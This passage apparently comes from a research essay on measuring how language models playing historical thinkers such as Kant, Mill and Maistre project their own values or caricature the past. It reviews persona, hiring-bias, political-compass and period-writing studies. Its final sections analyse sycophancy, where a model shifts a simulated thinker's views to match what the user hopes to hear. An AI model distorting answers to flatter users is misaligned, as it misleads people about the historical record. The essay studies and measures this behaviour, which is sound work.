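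Five thinkers are enough to explain the method but too few for a useful estimate. If simulated thinkers typically fall 0.3 away from the line, the 95% confidence interval for a slope of 0.5 runs from about 0 (complete convergence) to about 1 (no convergence). Twenty thinkers with the same spread of positions would narrow it to roughly 0.33 to 0.67. Asking the model to play Kant another thousand times would help much less, because the extra answers would all concern one thinker.

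### How questions and scoring can mislead

Refusals alone can look like projection. Suppose a model refuses 40% of requests to speak as Kant or Maistre but represents all five thinkers accurately whenever it answers. If the researcher scores each refusal as 0, Kant and Maistre both average −0.6. The slope is then 0.81 and the fixed point is about 0.63, fairly close to the default, even though the model didn't moderate any of its answers.

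Scoring refusals as disagreement can be worse. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) did this when it compared a small Llama model's replies to controversial statements with and without political personas. A second model rated the open replies, and for moral questions it counted practical help as endorsement and refusal as a challenge. On such a scale, a model that declines to argue for executions would count as opposing them. Reporting the refusal rate for each thinker and fitting the line to the remaining answers is better. Even then, the model may have given only the milder answers, so a high refusal rate for Kant makes his score hard to interpret.

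Researchers can reduce refusals by forcing the model to choose, as Lee and colleagues did by telling their models to always name a specific letter option. But a yes-or-no question about abolishing the death penalty has no accurate answer for Mill, who wanted to keep it for very few murderers. If a simulated Mill says no, he scores −1, the same as Kant, and the researcher may blame the model for a caricature that the question format produced. *Persona Perspectives* used both open and yes-or-no questions. A study of simulated thinkers could do the same and fit a separate line for each question type.

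The question's wording can also skew the measurement, because a model may tend to agree with whatever proposition it reads. If this tendency adds 0.1 to every answer about whether to abolish the penalty, the slope stays at 0.5 but the fixed point moves from 0.8 to 1. Asking whether to keep the penalty in half the prompts, and reversing those scores, cancels the effect. The question also shouldn't hint at the user's opinion, since the equation would then need a separate term for it.

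Open answers have to be scored, and if another language model acts as the judge, its bias can't be detected from the fixed point. Suppose the simulated thinkers are perfectly accurate, but the judge scores every answer as somewhat closer to its own view. If that view is also 0.8, the scores will have a slope below 1 and a fixed point of 0.8, exactly as if the simulated answers had shifted. A researcher can check for this by having the judge score passages the thinkers actually wrote, paraphrased and with names removed so that it is less likely to recognise them. If its scores for Kant's real passages are also too moderate, the judge is causing at least part of the shift. Human coders can also score a sample, though they may share the judge's bias.

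A judge's lean probably matters most for softened answers. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) found that when models distort historical events, they mostly do so by omission and euphemism. Completely fabricated claims accounted for only 0.8% to 4.2% of responses to neutral prompts, depending on the model. The study tested accounts of events rather than simulated people, but a simulated Kant could be vague in the same way. If he says only that grave crimes call for a grave response, he neither affirms nor denies that murderers must die. The scoring rules must specify in advance whether such an answer counts as −1, 0 or no answer.

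Famous quotations can make a model look more faithful than it is. Kant's remark about executing the last murderer in prison is in many textbooks, so a model may recite it without being able to reproduce his less famous views. If the simulated Kant in the example scores −1 for this reason and the other four scores don't change, the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.72. *Chronologic* left out much-quoted authors and tested four models for memorisation by asking them to fill in obscure names from some of its books. The models got none right in 240 attempts. A study of Kant and Bentham can't leave out famous authors, but it can ask about less familiar parts of their work. In the chapter that contains the remark about the last murderer, Kant also considers whether a condemned criminal may save his life by submitting to dangerous medical experiments, and says that a court would reject the offer with contempt.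 A model that can only recite the famous line may well answer that the court should accept.

Finally, a simulated thinker can reach the right verdict for a modern reason. *Justice After Identity* warns that models with an assigned identity may reproduce its vocabulary and attitudes without the reasoning behind them. Mill defended execution partly because he thought a quick death was less cruel than a lifetime of hard labour. A simulated Mill who says only that murderers deserve to die would still score −0.5 if he limits the penalty to the worst cases. Beccaria wanted to replace execution with perpetual slavery "in chains and fetters" because he thought it would frighten onlookers more than death. A simulated Beccaria who wants humane prisons and rehabilitation could still score +0.5.

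Coders can list each thinker's reasons from the text before they see the model's answers. *Time Machine Experiments* recorded a reason with each verdict, and a study of simulated thinkers could do the same and report how often the model's main reason is on the coders' list. A model with a slope near 1 that rarely gives the thinkers' own reasons would be getting their conclusions right but still projecting its own values into the arguments.

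## What experiments with assigned roles have found

In the experiment that comes closest to measuring projection, researchers asked a language model to pick job applicants as each of 99 historical figures would. They recorded its answers with and without a role but did not compare them with anything the figures had written about women and work. In other experiments, researchers assigned models an invented person or a political label as a role. Some of these roles changed the answers a great deal and others hardly at all.

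### Hiring as 99 historical figures

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) studied gender bias in hiring in *Who Gets the Callback?*. Using 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website, they told a model that two applicants, Mr. X and Ms. X, had the same skills and background, and asked it to choose one for an interview. The female callback rate is the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which the model chose Ms. X.

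The study tested six fairly small open models, whose rates ranged from 1.39% to 87.33%. Some of these rates depended heavily on word order. Ministral chose Ms. X 1.39% of the time when the prompt named her second and 99.86% of the time when it named her first. The rate for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, barely changed (41.02% and 41.13%), so the rest of the study used that model.

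They then put "Imagine you are" and a name in front of the same question. The names, which included William the Conqueror, Kant and Steven Spielberg, came from a 1999 television documentary about the most influential people of the past thousand years. Naming a figure raised the female callback rate except for Ronald Reagan, Elizabeth I, Machiavelli and the film director D.W. Griffith, for whom it fell by 2–5%. The rate was highest for campaigners for women: Mary Wollstonecraft (99.11%), Margaret Sanger (95.06%), Eleanor Roosevelt (94.48%) and Susan B. Anthony (94.10%).

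The names clearly mattered, since the rates ranged from under 40% to 99%, and Llama must have drawn on something it had learned about Wollstonecraft to give her the highest rate. But she did not call for choosing women over equally qualified men nearly every time. In 1792 she complained that women who could have practised as physicians or managed a shop were wasting their lives, which is an argument for letting women compete for jobs.

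Refusals make some of these percentages hard to interpret. Llama refused 5.88% of requests with no name and less than 1% as Shakespeare or Elvis Presley, but 47.68% as Sanger, 57.41% as Stalin and 98.81% as Hitler. Sanger's rate of 95.06% therefore covers only about half of the advertisements, and Llama chose a woman for about 50% of all the advertisements it received as Sanger. As Hitler, it declined to promote his ideology, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi dropped him from their later analyses. As Stalin, Sanger or Mao, it mostly objected to discriminating between the applicants. Sanger campaigned for birth control but also supported eugenics, which may be why Llama refused much more often as her than as Roosevelt.

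### A shift away from the unprompted answer

Llama's results are hard to reconcile with the simplest account of projection, in which a simulated thinker's answer lies between the documented position and the model's unprompted answer. Llama chose women 41.02% of the time when unprompted, and more often when simulating Rousseau or William the Conqueror. On the simple account, both men would have favoured hiring women even more strongly than their simulations did. But Rousseau wrote in *Émile* (1762) that the whole education of women should be planned in relation to men.

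The results make more sense if Llama moved the figures toward an answer it would endorse. An assistant will presumably agree that employers should give women an equal chance, even if it picks men slightly more often when sorting through job advertisements. When it plays a great historical figure, it may attribute this commendable attitude to the figure and so choose Ms. X.

Personality ratings give this explanation some support. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi asked Llama to rate how most people would see each figure on five traits, using a seven-point scale. Each additional point of openness to experience was associated with a female callback rate 9.42 percentage points higher. Llama rated Stalin at 2.15 for openness and the suffragist Elizabeth Stanton at 5.90, a gap that corresponds to a difference of about 35 percentage points in the callback rate. It rated Kant at 3.85 and Luther at 3.80.

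This suggests that Llama projects its idea of an admirable person, although "admirable" may be too broad. None of the other four traits had a statistically significant relationship with the callback rate. In a separate test, Llama chose applicants after reading a description of a personality with no name attached:

| Trait described | Women chosen, high version | Women chosen, low version |
|---|---|---|
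| Openness | 95.4% | 26.4% |
| Agreeableness | 78.6% | 11.0% |
| Extraversion | 43.8% | 61.5% |
| Emotional stability | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Conscientiousness | 23.1% | 47.8% |

Llama chose women much less often when playing a dutiful, self-disciplined character, even though most people admire such characters. The description of high openness also includes the words "your views are liberal", while the description of low openness mentions conservative views, so politics could account for part of that gap. Llama seems to project an open-minded progressive more than a generally admirable person.

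Even this progressive character is egalitarian only in the overall number of callbacks. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also adjusted the results so that women received half of the callbacks, then measured how much the two sexes' occupations differed. With no name in the prompt, about 25% of the women would have had to change occupation to match the men's distribution. When Llama played Einstein, Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie, the figure was 32–33%. The jobs for which the simulated Curie chose women also paid over a third less than those for which she chose men, compared with about 9% less when Llama had no role. The simulated Stalin had the lowest occupational gap, at 3.8%. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi suggest that this could reflect communist movements' emphasis on women's work, in which case the historical record would have influenced the answers.

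The study didn't swap the order of the applicants when it tested historical figures, and it didn't ask Llama to imagine an ordinary person with an invented name. We can infer this from its 40,177,324 queries, which make exactly 121 passes through the advertisements: six models in two word orders (12 passes), ten personality descriptions and 99 figures. Without these two checks, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the figures and how much from the words "Imagine you are".

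Assigning a model a role can also change its answers to questions unrelated to that role. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) measures these side effects and warns researchers against relying on simulated users without checking for them. Llama's choices as Beethoven may be an example, since he isn't known for anything related to hiring women.

The callback study is still the best evidence that a famous name can move a model away from the answer it gives without one, but it tested only one small model from 2024, which gave two-word replies. No known study has repeated it on a leading model from 2026. The callback study also didn't measure how accurately the model simulated any of the figures. Some of the 99 figures wrote about women's abilities or what work was proper for women, so a researcher could code their views and compare them with Llama's choices.

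### Two hundred invented people with similar answers

The 2024 experiment by Lee and colleagues is the older evidence that answers cluster on the same option whatever role the model is assigned. The most popular option received about 60% of answers on average, ranging from around 40% to more than 95% depending on the question.

The answers clustered more on some moral subjects than on others. When Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o played the invented people, they strongly endorsed compassion for those who suffer as the most crucial virtue in more than 70% of their answers, but strongly endorsed teaching all children to respect authority in only about half. If the same pattern holds for historical figures, Nietzsche's views on pity should be harder to simulate than Luther's on obedience, because the models' default on compassion is stronger.

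Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sets of 200 generated people. The average answers correlated at about 0.99 between sets, which they took as a sign of a deep-rooted bias in the models. But two random samples of 200 real people from the same population would also have very similar averages, because individual differences mostly cancel out. The correlation shows that the result didn't depend on which 200 people the researchers generated, but it shows little about whether the people within a set agreed with one another.

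The researchers drew each persona's attributes at random, which could also have increased the clustering. One example is a Black Muslim farm owner or manager who was born in Macao, lives in Italy, has the highest possible income and never went beyond early childhood education. A model's training data probably included very little text by or about anyone like him, so the model may simply give its default answers. The data included far more about Kant, so the experiment may overstate how much a famous thinker's answers would cluster, at least on subjects for which he is well known.

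### Political labels that move the answers

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, had seven open models with 7 to 72 billion weights answer the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented people. The test places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. In every model, most of the people scored in the left-libertarian quarter. Their average distance from the centre of their own cluster was between 0.76 and 1.57 points.

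Larger models also produced some people with very different politics. The researchers divided the compass into a grid, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 put at least one person in 49% of the cells, compared with 35% for the 8-billion version. A cell counts even if only one of the 200,000 people lands in it, so nearly everyone else could still be in the cluster. People whose descriptions connected them with history tended to land further to the economic left, and those connected with business further to the right.

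The cluster is roughly where the models score without a role. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also found that larger assistants with no persona mostly fell in the left-libertarian quadrant. That study varied the format of the questions so that a model that ignored their content would score near the centre. It therefore treats such a score as weak evidence of a model's politics, so a small model's apparent moderation may not be neutrality.

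Bernardelle and colleagues then added a political label to each description. The label "right-authoritarian" moved the larger Llama 3.1 model 4.67 points to the economic right and 7.18 points toward authoritarianism, and it moved the smaller version 4.52 and 3.71 points. The two Qwen models differed more from each other. The version with 7 billion weights moved 1.59 and 1.36 points, and the version with 72 billion moved 5.55 and 6.88. The default evidently isn't fixed, and larger models can move far from it when the prompt states a political position.

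The label "left-libertarian" moved the larger Llama by only 1.02 and 1.90 points. Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that models respond more strongly to right-authoritarian cues. But most of the invented people were already left-libertarian, so they had less distance to move. A model that played both labels perfectly would show a similar difference, so the difference is better evidence about the model's default than about which roles it resists.

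A historical name gives a model less explicit information about political views than these labels do. A user who asks a model to answer as Joseph de Maistre does not specify a position on any axis, so the model has to infer his politics from what it has learned about him. It is also unclear how far the labels should have moved the answers, because Bernardelle and colleagues had no answers from real right-authoritarians to compare them with.

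### Comparing assigned roles with real people

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues compared models' answers with human answers from a 2009 study that included 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives. They used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and an open model with few safety restrictions. Each model answered the questionnaire on five moral concerns with no role, then as a liberal or a conservative, and finally as 28 invented people with traits typical of one side or the other.

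This time the liberal label had more effect. On a six-point scale, it lowered the models' agreement with statements about purity by 1.67 points and about authority by 1.59, which brought both much closer to human liberals' answers. The conservative label made a statistically significant difference only on fairness, and the models' answers still differed from those of human conservatives on all five subjects.

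The two experiments' results probably differ because the models' starting positions differed. On the Political Compass Test, the models began close to the left-libertarian position. On the moral statements, they began by agreeing with those about authority and purity even more than human conservatives did, so a conservative label could change little. These high starting scores could come from a tendency to agree with any statement they read. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) found a different default on a related questionnaire, where models with no persona gave fairness an average rating of 4.41 and purity only 1.95.

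Adding a biography to the conservative label had a much larger effect. One biography described a 61-year-old Protestant who owned a hardware store in a small Iowa town. With such biographies, the models scored about 1.4 points above human conservatives on both purity and authority. A general tendency to agree can't explain all of this, because the scores were also 0.73 and 0.90 points higher than the same models' scores with no role. The default scores were already above those of human conservatives, and the biographies raised them further, so the error is exaggeration rather than projection.

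The size of the exaggeration is uncertain. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues chose traits that are especially common among American conservatives, and real people who had all of them might also score above the conservative average. The human answers were also 16 years old, and the researchers pooled four models that may have behaved differently. Even so, the result suggests that a role can change a model's answers a lot without making them faithful to the role. A model asked to play Maistre may stop sounding like an assistant but sound like a stereotypical conservative instead of Maistre.

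### Roles that match the default

A model can also seem to play a role well because it would have given the same answer anyway. *ANIMASK* (2026) tested for this in simulated stories by removing a fictional character's persona and having the same model decide again. The characters mostly acted as their personas required, but much of this behavior matched what the model did by default. The persona of one character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, yet the model made the same reversal in her story with and without this persona.

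If a model opposes the death penalty by default, a simulated Beccaria who opposes it is almost no evidence that the model knows Beccaria's views. Kant, who supported it, is a better test because the model has to depart from its default to get him right. The callback study would also benefit from separating figures whose views match the model's default from those whose views differ. Llama's unprompted rate was 41.02%, so a simulation of someone whose documented views implied a rate near 41% would look accurate even if the name had no effect.

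*ANIMASK* also found that a character can describe its persona accurately in an interview and still make the same decision the model makes without a persona. A simulated Kant might correctly explain why Kant thought murderers must die, then recommend mercy when a user describes a particular murderer and asks for a sentence. A questionnaire about Kant's principles would miss this error, and so would any of the experiments that collect one short answer at a time. Those experiments also miss any drift over a long conversation. To catch the error, a researcher would have to ask the same simulated thinker for both the principle and the verdict, and ask the model for a verdict with no role.

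## The opposite error: exaggerating how different the past was

A model playing Luther also misrepresents him if it rails against the Pope when a user asks for a soup recipe, even though it doesn't sound like an ordinary assistant. This error is caricature, the exaggeration of the traits that set a person or period apart from the present. A model that caricatured every thinker would produce a fitted line with a slope above 1. But a model can both caricature and project, sometimes in the same answer, so a slope above 1 doesn't rule out projection.

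### When a difference becomes a caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define a caricature as an answer that a reader could distinguish from what the model writes with no persona (individuation), and that exaggerates the persona's defining traits at the expense of the topic. Individuation alone isn't enough, because people really do differ. A simulated Kant who says that murderers must die sounds nothing like an assistant, but he is accurate. GPT-4 exaggerated, however, when it wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person. It mostly discussed identity and activism, whereas it discussed computers when writing as "a person".

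To measure exaggeration, Cheng and colleagues have the same model write three kinds of text: as the persona on the topic, on the topic with no persona, and as the persona with no topic. They use software to convert each text into numbers that roughly represent its meaning, then calculate where the first kind falls between the other two. The score runs from 0, where the answer reads like one written without a persona, to 1, where it reads like the persona writing without a topic. GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when it played political groups and marginalised racial or ethnic groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

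*Who Holds the Pen?* (Lamia, Hossain and Khan, 2025) applied this method to 197 events between 2000 and 2025. GPT-4o described each event twice, once as someone directly affected and once as someone at a distance, such as an analyst or a campaigner. A classifier told these accounts from the model's neutral descriptions 92.3% of the time for the directly affected and 94.9% for the others. Exaggeration scores averaged 0.458 for the directly affected and 0.384 for the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also exaggerated the directly affected more.

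GPT-4o responded in different roles to the Illinois governor's decision in 2003 to commute 167 death sentences. As a relative of a murder victim, it wrote that it felt as if justice had been "erased", and as a criminal justice advocate, it praised the governor's "moral courage". Both views are believable, but some relatives of murder victims oppose the death penalty, and a model that always portrayed them as demanding executions would hide that.

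The scores don't show how much of this is exaggeration, because Lamia and colleagues compared the model's text only with other text by the same model. A real survivor of a mine collapse might also talk mostly about lost friends. The personas were also roles in recent events, so the study provides little evidence about Luther or Kant. Its most suggestive result for simulated thinkers may be that the two accounts in each pair seldom conflicted. A second program estimated the probability that they contradicted each other at only 0.07 on average. Many of the pairs had no reason to disagree, but the result shows that a model can produce easily distinguishable voices whose claims are mostly compatible.

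### Testing models against period texts

*Chronologic* compares models' answers with what people actually wrote. It uses 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, including diaries, trial records, novels and textbooks. Each question comes with a description of the writer or publication. One describes Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist and physician who published a history of education in 1922, and asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced it, and that they founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum on the subject. A British commission of 1882 said that Macaulay had been decisive, which is also an authentic answer from the period but does not fit Basu.

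For 520 of the simpler questions, a judge model compares the answer with the authentic one and passes it if it is at least as good. The other 346, including every question that asks for a short piece of original writing, need a finer scale:

1. The judge compares the reference answers for a question in pairs and picks the one that fits the context better. The references are authentic passages and distractors, which are flawed answers by language models, by the researchers or by writers from another period or viewpoint.
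2. The researchers turn these results into a strength, θ, for each reference, much as chess federations rate players. Under this model, the probability that answer A beats answer B is 1/(1 + e^(θB − θA)).
3. The judge compares the new answer with every reference, in both orders, which gives it a θ of its own.
4. A second formula converts θ into a score out of 100. The researchers set it so that an authentic passage, held out and scored as if a model had written it, averages 90.

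A perfect imitation would therefore score about 90 on the writing ("generation") questions. The researchers also trained a separate model to estimate when a passage was written.

| Model | Generation score | Average dating error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 79.1 years too late |
| Talkie (conversational version) | 32.9 | 12.6 years too late |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 27.5 years too late |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period texts | 53.8 | 2.9 years too late |
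| GPT-5.4, wrong descriptions | 54.3 | 3.9 years too early |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 1.9 years too early |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 4.0 years too late |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 6.6 years too late |

The two best models are effectively tied, since the researchers treat only gaps of about 11 points or more as significant. Both score far above GPT-4o but about 18 points below authentic writing.

To test whether the descriptions of the writers mattered, the researchers shuffled them, so that GPT-5.4 received each question with a description of the wrong writer. Its generation score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so the model evidently uses the description. But its score with the wrong description was still higher than GPT-4.1's with the right one. The questions also contain clues about the context, and part of the score probably rewards general skill at period prose. A model could therefore score fairly well by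 writing as a generic Victorian, even though this would simulate Mill poorly.

### From too modern to too quaint

Until recently, the obvious fault in a model's period writing was that it sounded modern. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, giving it the date and an example to imitate. A model trained to date prose most often placed GPT-4o's continuations in the twenty-first century. Providing twenty examples worked no better than providing one.

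The newest models have largely stopped projecting their own default values onto historical figures. *Chronologic* reports, based on a reading of the models' answers, that they now tend to overplay whatever departs from present-day social norms. For example, they make characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where it doesn't suit them, and they make women exaggeratedly pious.

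This is the most direct evidence that strong recent models caricature the past, but it comes from reading the answers, without a count of how often it happens. The generation score can't confirm it, because answers lose points for sounding modern, knowing too much or taking the wrong side, as well as for excess piety. The dating error can't confirm it either, because a "thee" in an otherwise modern sentence might average out to roughly the right decade, and excess piety doesn't indicate a particular date.

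An informal test shows more clearly what the models get wrong. The researchers showed Claude Opus 5 four sentences about sleeves and asked which two came from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It correctly identified one as a language model's work. That sentence gave a general impression of the period's charm in place of its details. It said that a frill of lace gave "a light and graceful effect" but named no fabric or type of sleeve. An authentic sentence in the same set listed blue pique, white linen braid, pearl buttons and Valenciennes lace, and offered no opinion of the effect.

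Models can often recognise such failures in their own writing. The researchers showed each model its own answers that had scored below 50, each paired with the authentic passage. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rejected their own answer between 71% and 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models may have learned more about the period than their writing shows. But only one passage in each pair was written by a person, so they may have just recognised machine prose.

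Changing the training had mixed results. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 examples from period books almost eliminated its dating error and raised its generation score by nearly 10 points, but lowered its score for filling gaps in passages from 65.6 to 38.9. Talkie, a time-locked model trained on text from before 1930, wrote less convincingly than GPT-4.1, though it seems to have absorbed more of the period than it can express in conversation. It did better when the researchers measured which of several answers was most probable under each model, instead of having the models write. Talkie's base version chose the authentic answer to 24.9% of the generation questions, compared with 13.6% for a version of the same size trained on web text.

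### What the benchmark leaves open about thinkers

*Chronologic* leaves out famous authors, so a good score doesn't show that a model can simulate Kant. The benchmark also doesn't score moral positions separately, so an answer that gets the facts and manner right but softens the opinion could still do fairly well.

The judges are Claude models, so the published scores exclude Claude models. Six human readers checked 90 pairs of answers. They agreed with the automated ranking 68.9% of the time and with one another 66.7% of the time, so the judges were about as reliable as a human reader.

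Readers today also struggle to judge whether a passage fits its period. In the 2025 study, Underwood and colleagues first asked experts whether single passages were plausible for 1914, and the experts found it hard to decide how ethnocentric a writer of that year should sound. A new group of experts, asked to pick the real passage out of four, chose correctly 56% of the time. *Time Machine Experiments* also describes a well-established tendency to believe that earlier generations were more moral than people are now, a belief that survey evidence doesn't support. An overly pious Victorian might seem especially authentic to a reader who believes this.

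An exaggerated portrayal can still be more accurate than what a user already believes. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), chatbots that played Democrats and Republicans expressed more extreme views than real partisans hold. But Democrats had underestimated Republicans' support for green products so badly that the Republican chatbot was more accurate than their own guesses. Similarly, a student who thinks all Victorians were prudes might learn something from a simulated Victorian whose prudishness is only somewhat exaggerated.

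### Groups too far apart, members too alike

Simulated opinion surveys show that models can exaggerate the differences between groups while understating the differences within them. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents, then asked the models the questions those respondents had answered. The simulated Democrats and Republicans were 1.4 to 2.2 times as far apart as the real ones. Within each party, however, the models' answers had only 41% to 91% of the spread of the real answers.

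OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on both measures, so newer models aren't necessarily better in this respect. But it answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform.

The simulated Republicans converged on a stock Republican rather than on the model's default values, so they showed convergence without projection. Thinkers from one tradition could converge in the same way. Mill and Bentham both judged policies by their effect on happiness, but they were 1.5 points apart on the death penalty in the panel of five thinkers. If a model kept only 41% of that difference, they would be about 0.6 apart and might both sound like a stock utilitarian. The same model could also exaggerate their distance from Kant. Researchers would see only this caricature if they studied one thinker per tradition, and would see only the convergence if they studied just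 Mill and Bentham.

The simulated respondents were also too consistent. Their answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Bang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shi and Haupt that found excessive correlation in simulated philosophers too. A model with this tendency would have trouble reproducing the contradiction between Kant's ethics of 1785 and his lectures on slavery.

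### Old manners, modern reasons

A model can make both errors in one answer, exaggerating a period's style and attitudes while reasoning from present-day assumptions. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which the heroine of an 1860s novel refuses a proposal. The model might have her cast her eyes to heaven, call her suitor "thee", thank Providence for his good opinion, and then explain that she must discover who she is before she can belong to anyone. The piety is overdone, and her reason for refusing is modern. A novelist of the 1860s would more likely have had her refuse because she didn't love him, he was irreligious, or her father needed her.

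No study has counted answers like this, but *Chronologic* contains examples of modern assumptions in prose meant to sound old. Asked to write as a US Army engineer in 1861, GPT-4o recommended keeping both smooth-bore and rifled guns "until rifled technology matures further". An engineer of 1861 couldn't have been so sure that rifled guns would replace smooth-bores. The answer scored about 16 out of 100, and the researchers suspect that the quoted phrase was one reason.

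Some assumptions are much harder to notice. An 1888 medical textbook calls the ventricular stroke the "real cause" of blood flow, which implies that there is one cause. A present-day model calls the heartbeat the "primary driver", which allows for several.

A model can also give a movement's standard doctrine where a real member would have written something stranger. One question in *Chronologic* asks what a theosophical magazine of 1903 might have said about the soul after death. The magazine's answer is that the soul doesn't leave the body but retreats into the germ from which the body grew. A distractor begins "According to Theosophical doctrine" and describes a period of celestial rest before reincarnation. *Chronologic* accepts that this is consistent with theosophy but rejects it as too self-conscious. A theosophist writing for other theosophists has little reason to label the doctrine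 as theosophical.

Because a model's own tendencies persist when it plays a role, it is more likely to present modern reasoning in a period style. In *ANIMASK*, six models from different providers replayed 40 stories in character, and the replays converged. Elaborate instructions about a character's manner may therefore have little effect on the character's decisions.

A coder will report caricature if they score only the tone of such an answer, but may report projection if they score only the verdict. A study of simulated thinkers should therefore score wording, attitudes, reasons and verdict separately.

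### Which questions might bring out which error

One hypothesis is that caricature is more likely when a question gives the model little to discuss, or when it concerns something the thinker is famous for and an assistant can say without offence. Projection may be more likely when an assistant would avoid giving the accurate answer in its own voice, when the thinker's view is little known, or when the user asks for a decision about a particular person.

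A simulated Luther might quote scripture and curse the Devil when asked about gardening, but express regret when asked whether rulers should burn synagogues. A simulated Maistre might praise the executioner in general but spare a particular thief whom a user describes. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 caricatured most on general, uncontroversial topics, which supports the gardening example. No experiment has directly tested the other behaviors described here on historical figures.

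The thinker's politics might also affect how much a model exaggerates. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) cites evidence that models caricature right-leaning users more often than left-leaning ones. If the same holds for historical figures, models should caricature Maistre more often than Beccaria on questions where neither man's views would offend anyone.

A researcher could test the hypothesis by asking each simulated thinker about four kinds of documented view: famous and inoffensive, famous and offensive, obscure and inoffensive, and obscure and offensive. Caricature should be most common for the famous, inoffensive views and projection for the obscure, offensive ones. If both errors were equally common in all four groups, the hypothesis would be wrong. The error is hardest to predict for famous, offensive views, such as Luther's on the Jews, because the model has plenty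 of text to exaggerate but also a strong default against repeating it.

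## How projection differs from flattering the user

The viewer who asked the Luther avatar why he had been so anti-Jewish presumably disapproved of anti-Semitism, so an apology would have pleased that viewer. An apology also matched the values of a modern assistant. Sycophancy means shifting an answer toward what the particular user believes or wants to hear. The error was sycophancy if the model apologised because the question revealed disapproval, and projection if it would have apologised to anyone.

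Projection and sycophancy can produce the same sentence, so they have to be distinguished by their causes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) defines sycophancy as agreement between the response and a belief the user has expressed in the prompt. Users can also imply a belief, for example by naming their party. Sycophancy should therefore disappear when the prompt doesn't reveal the user's view, and change direction when the user changes sides. Projection should remain in both cases, and also when the user disagrees with the model's default values. For example, a model might wrongly tell a user who supports the death penalty that Kant opposed it, which doesn't flatter that user.

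*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes agreeing with a user's claim from exaggerated praise of the user. Only agreement can be confused with projection, since a model can praise the user without changing the historical figure's views. For example, a simulated Kant can call the user's question brilliant and still demand a murderer's execution, as the real Kant would.

### Keeping the thinker and changing the user

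To separate the two errors, a researcher can ask the same simulated thinker the same question on behalf of different users. Take Mill in 1868, who scored −0.5 on the death penalty because he wanted to keep it only for the worst murders. One prompt adds that the user wants to abolish the penalty (u = +1), and another that the user wants to keep it (u = −1). The fitted line then needs one more term:

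s = a + b·h + c·u

For a single thinker, a + b·h doesn't change, so c is half the difference between the two answers:

c = (answer at u = +1 − answer at u = −1) / 2

Suppose the simulated Mill scores 0.5 with both users. Then c is 0 and there is no sycophancy, but the answer is a full point from his documented position, toward the example model's default of 0.8. If he instead scores 0.7 with the abolitionist and 0.3 with the supporter, c is 0.2. The average is still 0.5, so the model projects as much as before and also flatters each user.

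The researcher also needs a prompt that doesn't mention the user's view. If Mill scores 0.7 on that prompt too, c is still 0.2, but his score changes only when the user supports the penalty. The model may be treating an unidentified user as an abolitionist. The researcher should also record the model's default answer for each user, because the user may shift that default, and the model may then project the shifted default onto Mill.

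A few controls would make the result easier to trust. Each test should start without stored information about the user, since people can reveal their views unintentionally through settings or a chatbot's memory (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, *Greener Than Humans?*, 2026). The judge should not see the user's statement, a precaution *Poli-Bias* (2026) takes in its test of political sycophancy. Some prompts should attribute the opinion to a neighbour instead of the user. If the answer shifts just as far, the cause is probably the words about abolition rather than the user's belief in them.

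Comparing c between thinkers also requires care. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the rate at which answers change does not separate how far a claim pushes the model from how firmly the model held its original answer. A model that has learned Kant's view from many textbooks, but Maistre's from only a few, might change its answer more often when answering as Maistre, even if the claims push it equally far.

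### Users who want a particular Mill

Admirers of Mill probably hope that he shared their view of the death penalty, whether they support or oppose it. If the model tells each of them what they hope to hear, the experiment will detect this.

A critic who wants a villain is harder to detect. An abolitionist who dislikes Mill may hope to hear that he was an enthusiast for hanging, so a flattering answer moves away from the critic's own opinion. Suppose the model gives these scores:

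| User | Wants to abolish the penalty | Wants to keep the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Admires Mill | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Dislikes Mill | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The abolitionists and the supporters both receive 0.5 on average, so the calculation gives c = 0 even though the model has moved toward what every user wanted. When the study includes critics, u should therefore stand for the answer the user hopes to hear from the thinker, which gives c = 0.2 here. A critic of Kant who hopes for a ruthless answer is hoping for the accurate one, so a sycophantic model could get Kant's verdict right merely by flattering the critic.

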